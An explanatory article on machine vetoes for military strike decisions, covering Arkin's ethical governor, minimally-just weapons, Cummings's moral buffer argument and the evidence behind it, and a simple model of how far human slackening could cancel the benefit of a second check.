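# Moral buffering and reduced human vigilance when a machine checks lethal decisions

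## What a machine check on a decision to fire is

A machine check is software that examines a proposed military strike and can warn against it or block it. In the arrangement considered here, a human still decides whether to fire, but the weapon releases only if the software also approves. Engineers and military ethicists have proposed such checks since the 2000s to protect hospitals, surrendering soldiers and civilians from an operator's haste or mistakes. The worry is that operators who know software will also examine a strike may come to treat the software as the real safeguard, and may then look less carefully or feel less responsible for the result than they would alone. If they become careless enough, civilians could be less protected than they would be by one careful human without the software.

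### Two keys

The best-known double approval is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes how a launch from an American missile silo takes two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both. Before turning the keys, the two officers of a Minuteman missile crew compare the code in the launch order with a code kept in a safe that has a separate lock for each officer. Either officer can hold up the launch at that console by leaving a key unturned.

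The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires each member of the team to know the safety requirements of the task, be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", and take immediate steps to stop one. A second person's presence alone therefore does not satisfy the rule. A second key-holder adds protection only to the extent that they can recognise an error and are looking for one.

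The nuclear rule also has a narrow purpose. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, and the safeguards exist to prevent accidents and unauthorised acts. Launch officers therefore verify that an order is genuine, but they are not asked to judge whether the target is the right one. A machine check on an ordinary strike is harder because it must identify wrongful strikes, which a sealed code cannot do. A wrongful strike is a proposed strike that a fully informed and careful reviewer would have stopped.

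Applied to a human and a machine, the rule requires both a human key and a machine key for a strike. A wrongful strike gets through only when both checkers fail to stop it. A checker's miss rate is the share of wrongful strikes it lets through. The drawback is that either checker can also stop a legitimate strike. If the human's miss rate stayed the same after the machine key was added, the machine key could never increase the share of wrongful strikes that get through. The dispute is about whether the human's miss rate would stay the same.

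### Arkin's ethical governor

The standard design for a machine key is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology prototyped in simulation in the late 2000s. Arkin named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe bounds. The software sits between the part of an armed robot that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is a machine veto because it can block a strike but cannot order one, though it can also change the weapon and the point of release.

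The governor takes in the proposed action, sensor data about the target with a score for how certain the identification is, and mission data such as the boundaries of the permitted area. It also uses stored constraints. Prohibitions from the laws of war are stored in long-term memory because they seldom change. The rules of engagement, which are the orders on the use of force for a particular mission, are stored in short-term memory. They can include obligations as well as prohibitions, such as an order to attack enemy convoys.

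The software first turns the incoming data into true-or-false statements, such as whether the target is inside the permitted zone or near a cultural landmark. Then it applies the constraints. A shot passes only if the identification is certain enough, no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation does. Without an order that requires the shot, the robot holds fire even if the shot is permitted. Finally, the software searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that does the least harm to civilians and buildings, and compares that harm with the target's military importance. If any of these tests fails, the governor sends a suppression message to a software gate in front of the weapon. The robot continues its mission, and the operator can find out which constraint stopped the shot.

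Arkin's group ran the governor on two simulated drone missions. The first was modelled on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan in which American forces held their fire. The drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In the second, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor moved the release point of a 500-pound bomb until both buildings were safe, although the people in the taxi might still have died. The missions show little more than that the logic runs as designed, because the figures for weapon damage were hypothetical and the designers assumed that sensors would be able to tell fighters from civilians, which is much of the real difficulty.

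A human can overrule the governor either to fire or to stop a shot. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adapts the two-key rule for firing after the governor has refused. Two people must authorise the shot, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator must read and tick off each constraint in question, and the system immediately notifies higher authorities. One person can stop a shot with a single action at the console. Arkin and colleagues doubted whether the override to fire should exist at all, since without it the system could err only on the side of not firing.

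Their design differs from a two-key system. Let $G = 1$ when the governor permits fire and $O = 1$ when the humans override it. The weapon can fire when exactly one of the two equals 1 (an "exclusive or"). In a strict two-key system, with $H = 1$ when the human approves the shot, the weapon can fire only when $G$ and $H$ both equal 1. So if the governor permits fire and the operator does nothing, the shot goes ahead in Arkin's autonomous mode but not under the two-key rule. Arkin's design comes closer to two keys when the operator fires the weapon directly. The software still tests the constraints, and if it finds a violation it displays a warning before the operator can fire, but it doesn't block the shot. Arkin and colleagues call this a "two-trigger" pull.

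### The responsibility advisor

The same paper describes a companion program, the responsibility advisor, which makes people accept responsibility openly and in advance. It was Arkin's reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could fairly be held to account for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. The user enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and picks a mission that a superior has already approved. The program presents each obligation to use force in plain language, along with related cases from the news. The user must accept each obligation before seeing the next. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the user's training. Finally, the user types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

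In Arkin and colleagues' test, an experimenter played a naïve user and confirmed that the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Experiments on whether real users then obey the laws of war more closely were still in progress. The advisor puts on record who is responsible, but that person may not feel responsible an hour later, when the drone finds a target, and even someone who does may not look at the target carefully.

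### Weapons that refuse only plainly protected targets

Software that works out everything the laws of war permit must make many judgements, including whether civilian harm is proportionate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) argued for a much narrower "minimally-just" weapon that handles only what is clearly forbidden. They contrast it with a "maximally-just" machine, which works out the full range of what is ethically permissible, and describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of one. With a minimally-just weapon, humans choose the target in the usual way and send the order to the weapon. If its seeker then detects an unexpected red cross, signal of surrender or protected site, the weapon abandons the order and follows a preset failsafe. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) repeats the contrast and adds that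 a maximally-just machine may not be capable of the human judgements that humanitarian law calls for.

An obvious objection is that fighters would paint red crosses on their roofs. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a war crime, that a check with the Red Cross would expose false sites, and that the weapon responds only to the *unexpected* presence of something protected. If planners already know about the emblem and have judged it a fraud, the weapon does not overrule them. This answers the objection but limits the veto, which then catches surprises and leaves errors of judgement with the human. Galliott and Scholz also consider markings that fool image-recognition software. Researchers had altered a stop sign so that a program read it as a speed limit sign, but in a later experiment, software that first had to locate the sign in a scene made no such errors. Galliott and Scholz side with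 the later result but ask for more research.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related idea, a sign for medical units that machines could detect by several kinds of signal. An approaching weapon that detected the sign would destroy itself or ask a human to abort. A company in Australia has built Athena AI, which Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, trace to the minimally-just idea. Its image classifier looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, injuries and signs of surrender, and alerts the operator that a person or object must not be attacked. The operator still makes the decision and, according to Roberson and colleagues, needs training in when to trust the tool and when to cross-check it.

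That training matters because operators can easily misread a narrow check. A weapon built to recognise emblems will not veto a strike on a family home, because the home carries no emblem. An operator who takes the lack of a veto to mean that the strike is lawful is relying on a check the software never made. Galliott and Scholz warn that operators of more complex systems may come to rely on machines for hard decisions and lose their own moral skill. A simple veto gives operators less to rely on, but it does not obviously avoid this problem.

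### Recommending targets and checking them

Athena AI is a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a decision formally made by a human. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats such systems separately from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action. It counts human over-reliance among the risks of decision-support systems. These systems include both software that proposes targets and software that checks targets proposed by someone else.

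When a program that proposes targets errs and the human goes along, people die in a strike that no one might otherwise have considered. A program that only checks decisions to fire can prevent strikes. If it misses a wrongful one, the human is in the same position as without it, provided they looked just as hard. Evidence about people who follow a machine's recommendations applies only partly to machine checks, because a person working with a check is usually relying on the absence of an alarm.

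### Before, alongside or after the human

It also matters when the software runs, and often it screens plans before a person sees them. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) describes a "deterministic checkpoint", where a person or a predictable, testable piece of software reviews what an autonomous system plans to do. In one version, the software tests the plan against set bounds and passes the plan and the test result to an operator, who gives a go or no-go. The operator therefore has the machine's result before forming a view. If the software also discards the plans that fail, the operator sees few wrongful strikes, only those the software could not recognise.

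Alternatively, the human and the machine can judge independently, without seeing each other's answers. This arrangement is the closest to the two launch officers with their sealed codes. The human has no verdict to copy but still knows that a second check exists. The judgments are also not fully independent if both rely on the same outdated map, because both may then mistake the same school for a barracks and approve the strike. Under the Department of Defense guide, designers should minimise such "common-cause failures", in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

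In the remaining arrangement, the machine is a backstop that runs after the human decides. The minimally-just weapon and Arkin's two-trigger warning both work this way. Again, the human has no verdict to copy when deciding, only the expectation that the software will catch a mistake. Experiments in which people receive a machine's answer before giving their own are therefore most relevant to screening. For independent checks and backstops, the better evidence comes from studies of people who know only that someone or something else is also checking.

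### Four names for what might go wrong

Automation complacency means checking a machine, or the task shared with it, less than the machine's reliability and the stakes warrant. The definition includes this standard because checking a reliable machine less often can be a sensible use of attention. A drone operator who stops comparing the target's position with the map after months without a false identification has become complacent. Kiernan notes in *Human Factors Considerations in Autonomous Lethal Unmanned Aerial Systems* that a heavy workload seems to make complacency worse, which is a problem for militaries that want each operator to handle more aircraft.

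Automation bias is following a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, against other available evidence. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe a 1992 experiment in a NASA flight simulator. An automatic checklist recommended shutting down one engine while the ordinary gauges showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of the crews with the automatic checklist shut down the recommended engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. This is an error of commission, which means acting on a machine's wrong advice. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, and it is the more likely danger when a machine can veto a decision to fire. People can also reject advice they should follow, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

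A moral buffer, in the engineer Mary Cummings's phrase, is an interface or process that lets people distance themselves morally from harm they cause. For example, an officer might click "approve" beneath a green "cleared" label and later think of the deaths as something the system cleared. The buffer changes felt responsibility, which is how far a person reports being answerable for an outcome. Felt responsibility can change without a change in care. One officer might feel little guilt and still check every item because of training, while another might feel fully responsible but fail to notice the school because of tiredness.

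Social loafing is making less effort on a shared task than on the same task done alone. For example, people in a tug-of-war team each pull less hard than they would by themselves. Only experiments can settle whether people also loaf when they share a task with software.

Any of these could occur without cancelling the machine's benefit. A human who misses slightly more wrongful strikes, but works with software that catches many of them, may still let fewer through than a vigilant human alone. The question is whether the human miss rate rises when designers add a machine key, and whether it rises enough to matter.

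## The argument that a machine check becomes a moral buffer

Mary Cummings's idea of the moral buffer is the best-known reason to expect people to become less careful about lethal decisions when they share those decisions with software. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, introduced it in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), which dealt with weapons so autonomous that they need a person only when their goal changes. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) presented a fuller version for designers of both weapons and medical software. Her examples mostly involve software that makes recommendations, so the argument needs some reworking before it applies to software that can only block a strike.

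### How the argument runs

The argument begins with physical distance. Someone who launches a missile from 1,000 miles away knows that people will die but does not see it happen. Cummings thinks a computer screen adds emotional distance, especially when it looks like a video game. One of her examples is a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She concedes that a designer could defend the dog as a way to avoid adding to a planner's stress, but she objects to making the planning of certain death feel like fun.

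People also tend to treat computers as agents with intentions. Airline pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight software. People do this most with software that has a lot of power to act and gives its users little feedback. Cummings also cites interviews by Friedman and Millet with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors even though they knew how computers work.

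If the software is usually right, its users may come to see it as a legitimate authority. They can then assign it part of the responsibility for what they do and say they only followed its recommendation. A large organisation makes this easier, because someone who handles one small part of an operation may have little sense of what the whole operation does. Cummings suggested that the computer becomes another member of the group, so people offload responsibility onto it as they do onto colleagues. She presented this as likely but said it needed much more research.

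Her clearest example comes from intensive care. APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) is a scoring system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its predictions are good for groups of patients but less suited to individuals, and its designers recommend it only for consultation. Cummings describes how, when staff are overworked and the scores keep proving accurate, a doctor who once weighed the score against other evidence could begin to follow it unless something looks wrong. A doctor who withdraws life support can then attribute the decision to the computer and think, "I didn't make the decision".

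The APACHE example is a good illustration because nobody in it has to behave badly or even notice the change. But Cummings wrote only that APACHE could become a moral buffer, and did not report a hospital where it had. She also had no experiment that followed people through the whole sequence, from distance to offloaded responsibility, and drew the support for each step from a different field.

### Moral buffers and moral disengagement

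In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002), the psychologist Albert Bandura had already described how decent people come to do cruel things. He starts from the idea that people normally keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them. Moral disengagement switches off that self-condemnation. People can disengage by renaming the act ("servicing the target"), ignoring its effects or dehumanising the victims. They can also displace responsibility onto an authority who gave the order, or diffuse it by dividing the work or deciding as a group.

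Cummings describes moral buffers as related to Bandura's moral disengagement but distinct from it. Moral disengagement happens in a person's mind, and in her reading people do it to carry out reprehensible acts. A moral buffer is something outside the person, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that makes it less clear who is responsible. She says that buffers can be "conduits" for moral disengagement. An officer who calls a village a "target set" to feel less guilty is disengaging. If the software prints "target set" on every order, the officer gets the same relief without seeking it. This is why Cummings addresses designers, who can remove a buffer without changing anyone's character.

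### The obedience experiments

Cummings's main experimental evidence about distance comes from Stanley Milgram's studies of 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told a volunteer "teacher" to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes on a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. She says that 70% of the teachers refused when they could see the learner, compared with 35% when the learner was remote and out of contact.

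The 70% figure belongs to a different condition. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. These are the four conditions that varied the distance between teacher and learner:

| Position of the learner | Teachers who went to the maximum shock | Teachers who stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 35% |
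| Next room, audible cries | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| Same room, with the teacher holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |

So 60% refused when the learner was in the same room, an increase of 25 percentage points instead of 35, and refusals reached 70% only with physical contact. Cummings's general point still holds. When Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, closeness to the learner reduced obedience even after they allowed for other differences between the conditions. Oddly, though, hearing the learner's cries from another room changed the result by only one person, even though the cries told participants more about the learner's suffering.

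The experiments are also weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Many participants doubted that the set-up was real, and recordings show that the experimenter often departed from the script. Milgram's conditions also differed in ways other than distance. To isolate the effect of distance, Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four versions of a milder procedure, and Medical Xpress (2024) reports that people obeyed more when the authority was physically close. That result concerns distance from the person giving orders, so it doesn't show how much distance from the victim matters.

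One of Milgram's lesser-known conditions is closer to the worry about sharing a decision. The participant only read out the test words while someone else, secretly working for Milgram, gave the shocks. Of the 40 participants, 37 continued to the end. People went along with harm most readily when someone else inflicted it, whereas a person using a weapon with a machine veto still fires it themselves.

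### Resistance to killing and the drone crews

Cummings turned to Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and psychologist, for evidence from war. Grossman holds that most people deeply resist killing, and that this resistance is strongest in hand-to-hand combat and weakest among bomber and artillery crews. Cummings reproduces his graph of this pattern and repeats his finding that almost nobody refuses to fire from far away.

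Historians dispute the evidence for this resistance. Grossman relied heavily on S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian of the Second World War, who claimed that no more than about a fifth of soldiers fired their weapons in combat. Later researchers found no sign in Marshall's surviving notebooks that he had done the counting this figure requires. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, concluded from Canadian experience that it is premature to apply Marshall's findings beyond the soldiers he studied. Canadian infantry officers who filled in questionnaires after combat complained, if anything, that their men fired too much. Grossman replied to Engen in the *Canadian Military Journal*. According to a wiki page, Extreme Juxtaposition's *On Killing (nonfiction)*, he argued that later studies and practical experience had confirmed Marshall's findings.

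The moral buffer argument assumes that soldiers resist killing at close range and that distance removes this resistance. If soldiers at close range are readier to kill than Grossman believes, they differ less from bomber crews. Bomber crews also work in teams and under orders, which might explain their obedience even if distance has no effect.

Drone crews are a more recent test, since they kill from another continent but may watch their targets on video for a long time first. Bandura (2017) applied his theory of moral disengagement to them in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*. Lee (2017) objected in *Drone crews and moral engagement* that Bandura had assumed a narrow and illegitimate use of American drones, when crews from other countries operate in recognised conflicts under the laws of war. Bandura (2017) replied in *Moral disengagement revisited* that crews can be morally committed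 to the mission while disengaging from the killing it requires.

Research on drone crews' mental health gives mixed support to the idea that they are detached. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) cites a comparison by Otto and Webber that found no significant difference in diagnosed mental health problems between pilots of remote and crewed aircraft, and other research that found more symptoms in drone crews. A former commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada described the target as 18 inches away, the distance to the screen. The research is thin, and *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson et al., 2017) found that much of the discussion came from parties invested in defending or condemning drones. Distress also has many causes, such as shift work, and a pilot who suffers months later may still have felt detached when firing.

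### When the machine can only block

Suppose an air force adds a machine veto to its drones. The operator sits as far from the target as before and sees the same video. Even if Milgram and Grossman were entirely right about distance, their evidence would explain only why remote operators feel less restraint in general, not why the veto would reduce it further. If the veto works as a moral buffer, the effect must come from the operator treating the software as an agent or an authority, or sharing the decision with it.

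The software can forbid a strike but never orders one, and the difference between permission and orders was large in Milgram's experiments. When the experimenter let the teacher choose the strength of the shocks, only 1 person in 40 went to the maximum, so permission alone rarely led people to do serious harm. Seeing someone else refuse also made people much more likely to stop. When two fellow teachers, both secretly working for Milgram, refused to continue, only 4 in 40 went to the maximum. A machine that visibly blocks a strike might therefore encourage an operator to doubt the next one. But Milgram's teachers had no reason of their own to hurt the learner, while a drone operator usually has orders and a target believed to be dangerous, so the absence of a veto only has to remove a doubt.

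A machine veto also changes the excuse an operator can give. An operator whose software recommends strikes can say, "The computer told me to," while one whose software can veto them can say, "The computer would have stopped me." The first excuse is available only when the software recommended the strike. The second is available for every strike that goes ahead, because each has passed the machine check by design. An operator can also rely on the absence of a veto without ever looking at the software's output.

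How good an excuse this is depends on how much the absence of a flag lowers the odds that a strike is wrongful. Let $m$ be the share of wrongful strikes the machine misses and $p$ the share of legitimate strikes it lets through. When the machine does not flag a strike, the odds that the strike is wrongful are multiplied by $m/p$. If 100 of 10,000 proposed strikes are wrongful, and the machine misses 40% of those and passes all the legitimate ones, it lets through 40 wrongful strikes and 9,900 legitimate ones. Before any human review, a strike that has passed therefore has about a 1 in 250 chance of being wrongful, compared with 1 in 100 at the start.

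Some reassurance is therefore justified. But the software could not recognise the 40 wrongful strikes that remain, so the human is the only safeguard left against them. The miss rate is also an average, and it varies with the kind of error. A weapon that looks only for protective emblems misses every strike on an unmarked family home, yet the operator sees no warning in that case, just as when the weapon has checked a hospital and raised no alarm.

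In Bandura's terms, a recommendation encourages people to *displace* responsibility onto something that seems to give instructions, whereas a veto encourages them to *diffuse* it by sharing it with a fellow checker. Social loafing is therefore a better model for the veto than obedience to Milgram's experimenter. Cummings's passing suggestion that the computer counts as another member of the group also deserves more weight.

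The thought can also occur before or after the decision. An operator who thinks "the computer will stop me if I'm wrong" before deciding has a reason to look less carefully. Thinking "the computer would have stopped me" afterwards can ease the operator's conscience and might affect the next strike, but it can't affect the one already decided. Arkin's responsibility advisor, which makes users accept responsibility by name before a mission, is aimed mainly at the excuse made afterwards.

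### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the veto can answer that a human still decides to fire and the software can only block the strike. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly argues that a military system can leave control and responsibility with its users if they use it to extend their own will. This is a good answer to the question of who *is* responsible. A driver who runs someone over can't blame the emergency brake for failing to engage. But drivers may still come to rely on the brake, and Cummings's claim is about what people feel and do, which this answer doesn't settle.

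Alexander challenges the psychology more directly, arguing that operators may become "enmeshed" with their machines and feel responsible for what the machines do. Bomb-disposal soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, and some held funeral-like rituals for robots that were destroyed. A commander may feel responsible for a Marine who commits a crime, even though the Marine is an agent who acted alone. So treating a machine as an agent need not lead people to offload responsibility onto it. Alexander calls his argument a theoretical exploration, and soldiers' attachment to robots they work with in danger may not carry over to software that only alerts an operator when it detects a problem. Still, he identifies a weak step in Cummings's reasoning, since people often feel responsible for partners they see as agents.

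Some relief from the burden might also improve judgment. Alexander quotes Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, who expects that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if machines bore the burden of killing. Moral injury is lasting damage to the conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Scharre also warns against using algorithms as "a moral crutch". A veto offers less relief than an autonomous weapon, because the human still chooses to kill. But an operator who is less afraid of a terrible mistake might think more clearly, and Cummings herself accepts that police officers, doctors and soldiers need some emotional distance to do their work. This reply holds only if operators lose some of the dread but still check for themselves, which a veto doesn't guarantee.

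Cummings later became much more sceptical of last-minute human checks. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that stress, time pressure and too much information make people poor supervisors of a weapon in flight. The most meaningful human control, she wrote, is to decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. She proposed two layers of "meaningful human certification", in which senior people certify that a target is legitimate and engineers must prove through rigorous testing that an autonomous weapon identifies and engages targets better than humans would in similar circumstances. She thought the vision software of the time fell well short of this standard for moving targets. She also wanted to end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for accidents on the battlefield.

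This weakens the case against a machine key in one respect, because if hurried operators catch few errors anyway, there is less human vigilance for the software to erode. But certification doesn't remove the moral buffer and could make it worse, because a certificate would make the software look like a legitimate authority. Testing the software alone would also miss any change in the people who use it. Her example shows that early human approval can fail as well. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had used faulty maps and the review process did not catch the error. For a weapon that needs two keys, the relevant test would measure how many wrongful strikes get past the human and the software together.

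### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor describes a slower version of the problem, which she calls moral deskilling. She argues that people acquire moral judgment largely through practice, much as they acquire other skills, and can lose it when technology takes the practice away. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz writes about AI weapons and the "de-skilled moral agent". She begins with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that computers and people work on such different time scales that substituting one for the other in war could be disastrous.

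A moral buffer could appear in a single shift and disappear when someone switches the software off, whereas deskilling would take years and remain after the software was gone. Deskilling might also go unnoticed while the software worked well, since operators would seldom face a case that depended entirely on them.

How much a veto would deskill people depends on when it runs. If software discards bad plans before an officer sees them, the officer loses the cases that could help them learn to recognise a bad plan. If the software runs as a backstop after the officer has decided, the officer still gets practice judging plans. They might even learn from each block if the software explains it and they have time to think about it. But officers get no feedback from the backstop on errors that both they and the software miss, and over the years the absence of blocks could lead them to overestimate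 their own judgment.

### What each claim predicts

Two predictions need to be measured differently. One is that operators who know that software will also examine a strike will check less than operators who work alone. They should open fewer sources of information, spend less time on each case and miss more wrongful strikes. The decline should be steeper when they believe the software is reliable or when they are busy. If attention is the whole explanation, the decline should be just as clear in tasks where nobody could get hurt, such as looking for faults on a gauge.

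The other prediction is that operators with a machine veto will report feeling less responsible for a death than operators without one, even when both check equally carefully. The difference should be larger when the designers present the software as an authority, for instance with a "cleared" label. It should be smaller when the operators know that the software never examined the feature that made the strike wrongful, because then they can't say that it would have stopped them.

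Moral buffering and reduced vigilance could each occur without the other. Bandura observes that the best functionaries have a strong sense of duty to their superiors and feel no personal responsibility for the harm they cause. He also cites an experiment by Tilker in which a high sense of responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm they were doing.

Cummings's argument requires that people check less because they feel less responsible. Her best evidence is an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Those participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission. This shows that people check a machine better when they expect to answer to someone, but not that the machine had made them feel less responsible. To test this link, an experimenter would have to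 add a machine veto, measure whether people felt less responsible, and then restore their sense of responsibility while keeping the veto to see whether they caught more of the wrongful strikes.

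## How much human slackening would cancel the benefit of a second check

How far operators would have to slacken to cancel the benefit of a machine key depends mainly on how good the software is.

Let $h$ be the miss rate of a human who checks alone, $h'$ the same person's miss rate after the designers add a machine key, and $m$ the machine's miss rate. If the two miss strikes independently of each other, the share of wrongful strikes that gets past both is $h'm$. The pair is worse than the lone human when

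$$h'm > h, \quad \text{which means} \quad h' > \frac{h}{m}.$$

No miss rate can exceed 1, so the pair can do worse than a lone officer only if the machine's miss rate, $m$, is greater than the lone officer's, $h$. Suppose a lone officer misses 20% of wrongful strikes and the machine misses 15%. Even if the officer then approved every strike without reading it, only 15% of wrongful strikes would get through. This is a strong argument for a machine veto because it holds however careless people become. But it holds only if the machine misses fewer wrongful strikes than a careful human does, on the mix of errors that actually occurs.

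Engineers use the same multiplication for backup parts. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) gives the example of two parts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and so a 1 in 100 million chance of failing together. He also describes how volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 in 1982, which the industry had considered practically impossible. If a human and a machine share a blind spot, $h'm$ is likewise too optimistic.

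### An invented example

Suppose a headquarters proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are wrongful. All figures in this example are invented. The machine can detect the error in 40 of the 50, for example because the target has a hospital emblem on its roof. It can't detect the other 10, for example because a stale database entry still lists a school as a barracks. An officer could find the stale entry by looking at recent photographs, but the machine has only the database.

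An officer working alone misses 20% of both visible and invisible errors, so 10 of the 50 wrongful strikes go ahead. The machine catches 90% of the 40 visible errors and none of the 10 invisible ones, so it misses 14 of the 50, and $m$ is 0.28. Because this is higher than the officer's miss rate of 0.2, enough slackening could make the pair worse than the officer alone.

| Who checks | Visible errors that pass | Invisible errors that pass | Total |
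|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone, missing 20% | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Officer and machine, officer still missing 20% | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Officer and machine, officer missing 50% | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Officer and machine, officer missing 71% | 2.9 | 7.1 | 10 |

The benefit of the machine key disappears when the officer misses about 71% of wrongful strikes ($0.2/0.28$). An officer who used to catch 80% of them would have to catch fewer than about 29% before adding the key did net harm. That is a severe decline, and if the officer became only a little less attentive, the system would still be safer than it was without the machine.

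A lower total can still leave some people at greater risk. When the officer's miss rate rises to 50%, the total falls from 10 to 7, but the number of invisible errors that pass rises from 2 to 5. The machine misses all of these errors, so any slackening by the officer makes them more likely to pass. The children in the misrecorded school are in more danger than before, although the system as a whole is safer.

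The break-even point also depends on how common each kind of error is. If 20 of the 50 errors were invisible, the machine would miss 23 and the officer's break-even miss rate would fall to about 43%. The mix could change during a war, for example if people moved into buildings faster than anyone updated the database, and the software would not show the change.

### An operator who weighs effort against harm

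Human miss rates might rise because checking takes effort and achieves less when the software would have stopped many of the same strikes anyway. A simple model shows how much they could rise.

Let $e$ be the operator's catch rate, which is 1 minus the miss rate. Suppose the effort needed to reach it costs the operator $ke^2/2$, so that each further improvement is harder than the last. Let $L$ be the harm the operator would expect if nobody stopped any wrongful strikes, weighted by how much the operator cares about it. The operator knows the machine's miss rate $m$ and chooses $e$ to minimise

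$$\frac{ke^2}{2} + Lm(1-e).$$

The first term is the burden of checking and the second is the harm from strikes that both checkers miss. At the minimum, a little more effort costs exactly as much as the harm it prevents, so $ke = Lm$. Without a machine, $m$ equals 1 and the catch rate is $e_0 = L/k$. With one, the catch rate is

$$e = me_0.$$

The operator's catch rate is therefore multiplied by the machine's miss rate. In the invented example, $e_0$ is 0.8 and $m$ is 0.28, so the catch rate falls to 0.224. The operator now misses 77.6% of the 14 wrongful strikes that the machine lets through, so adding the machine key slightly increases the number that pass, from 10 to 10.9.

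More generally, the pair is worse when $m(1-me_0)$ is greater than $1-e_0$. Collecting the terms gives $(1-m)\,[e_0(1+m)-1] > 0$, so for any machine that catches something the condition is

$$m > \frac{1-e_0}{e_0}.$$

For an operator who catches 80% alone, this threshold is 0.25, and the miss rate of the machine in the example slightly exceeds it. An operator who catches half or less alone can't become a net danger, because the threshold is then at least 1. Slackening does the most damage when operators were careful to begin with, so one who catches 95% alone becomes a net danger with any machine that misses more than about 5%.

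The operator's behaviour is rational in the narrow sense that it best serves the operator's own interests. In the example, the operator's burden of effort falls by 92%, while civilians bear a 9% rise in expected harm. Because the person who saves the effort is not the one harmed, the economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats reliability as a public good. In one case it considers, the outcome depends only on the best effort anyone makes, so whoever gains most relative to the burden of effort does all the work and everyone else free-rides. A human and a software checker that can each stop a strike come close to this case, but the software's effort is fixed in advance, so only the human can free-ride.

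The model also separates reduced vigilance from moral buffering. Here only $m$ changes, so the operator slackens without feeling any less responsible. A moral buffer would lower $L$, the weight the operator gives to the harm. If the veto also halved $L$, the catch rate would fall further, to 11.2%, and 12.4 wrongful strikes would pass.

A commander could try to raise $L$, for instance by investigating every wrongful strike and holding the operator to account. In the example, raising $L$ by 28% would restore break-even, but restoring the original 80% catch rate would require raising it to about 3.6 times its original value. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a similar result for people paid to correct an AI's work. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to $1/p$, where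 $p$ is the AI's error rate. Under other payment rules based only on accuracy, the required payment also grows without limit as the AI improves. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the paradox could lead organisations to prefer less reliable AI because such AI keeps people engaged.

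### How much depends on the cost of effort

In the effort model, a mediocre machine does more harm than either a very bad or a very good one. With $e_0$ at 0.8, the most harmful machine misses 62.5% of wrongful strikes, and the operator catches only half of those, so 15.6 wrongful strikes pass. With a machine that misses 10%, only 4.6 pass, although the operator hardly checks.

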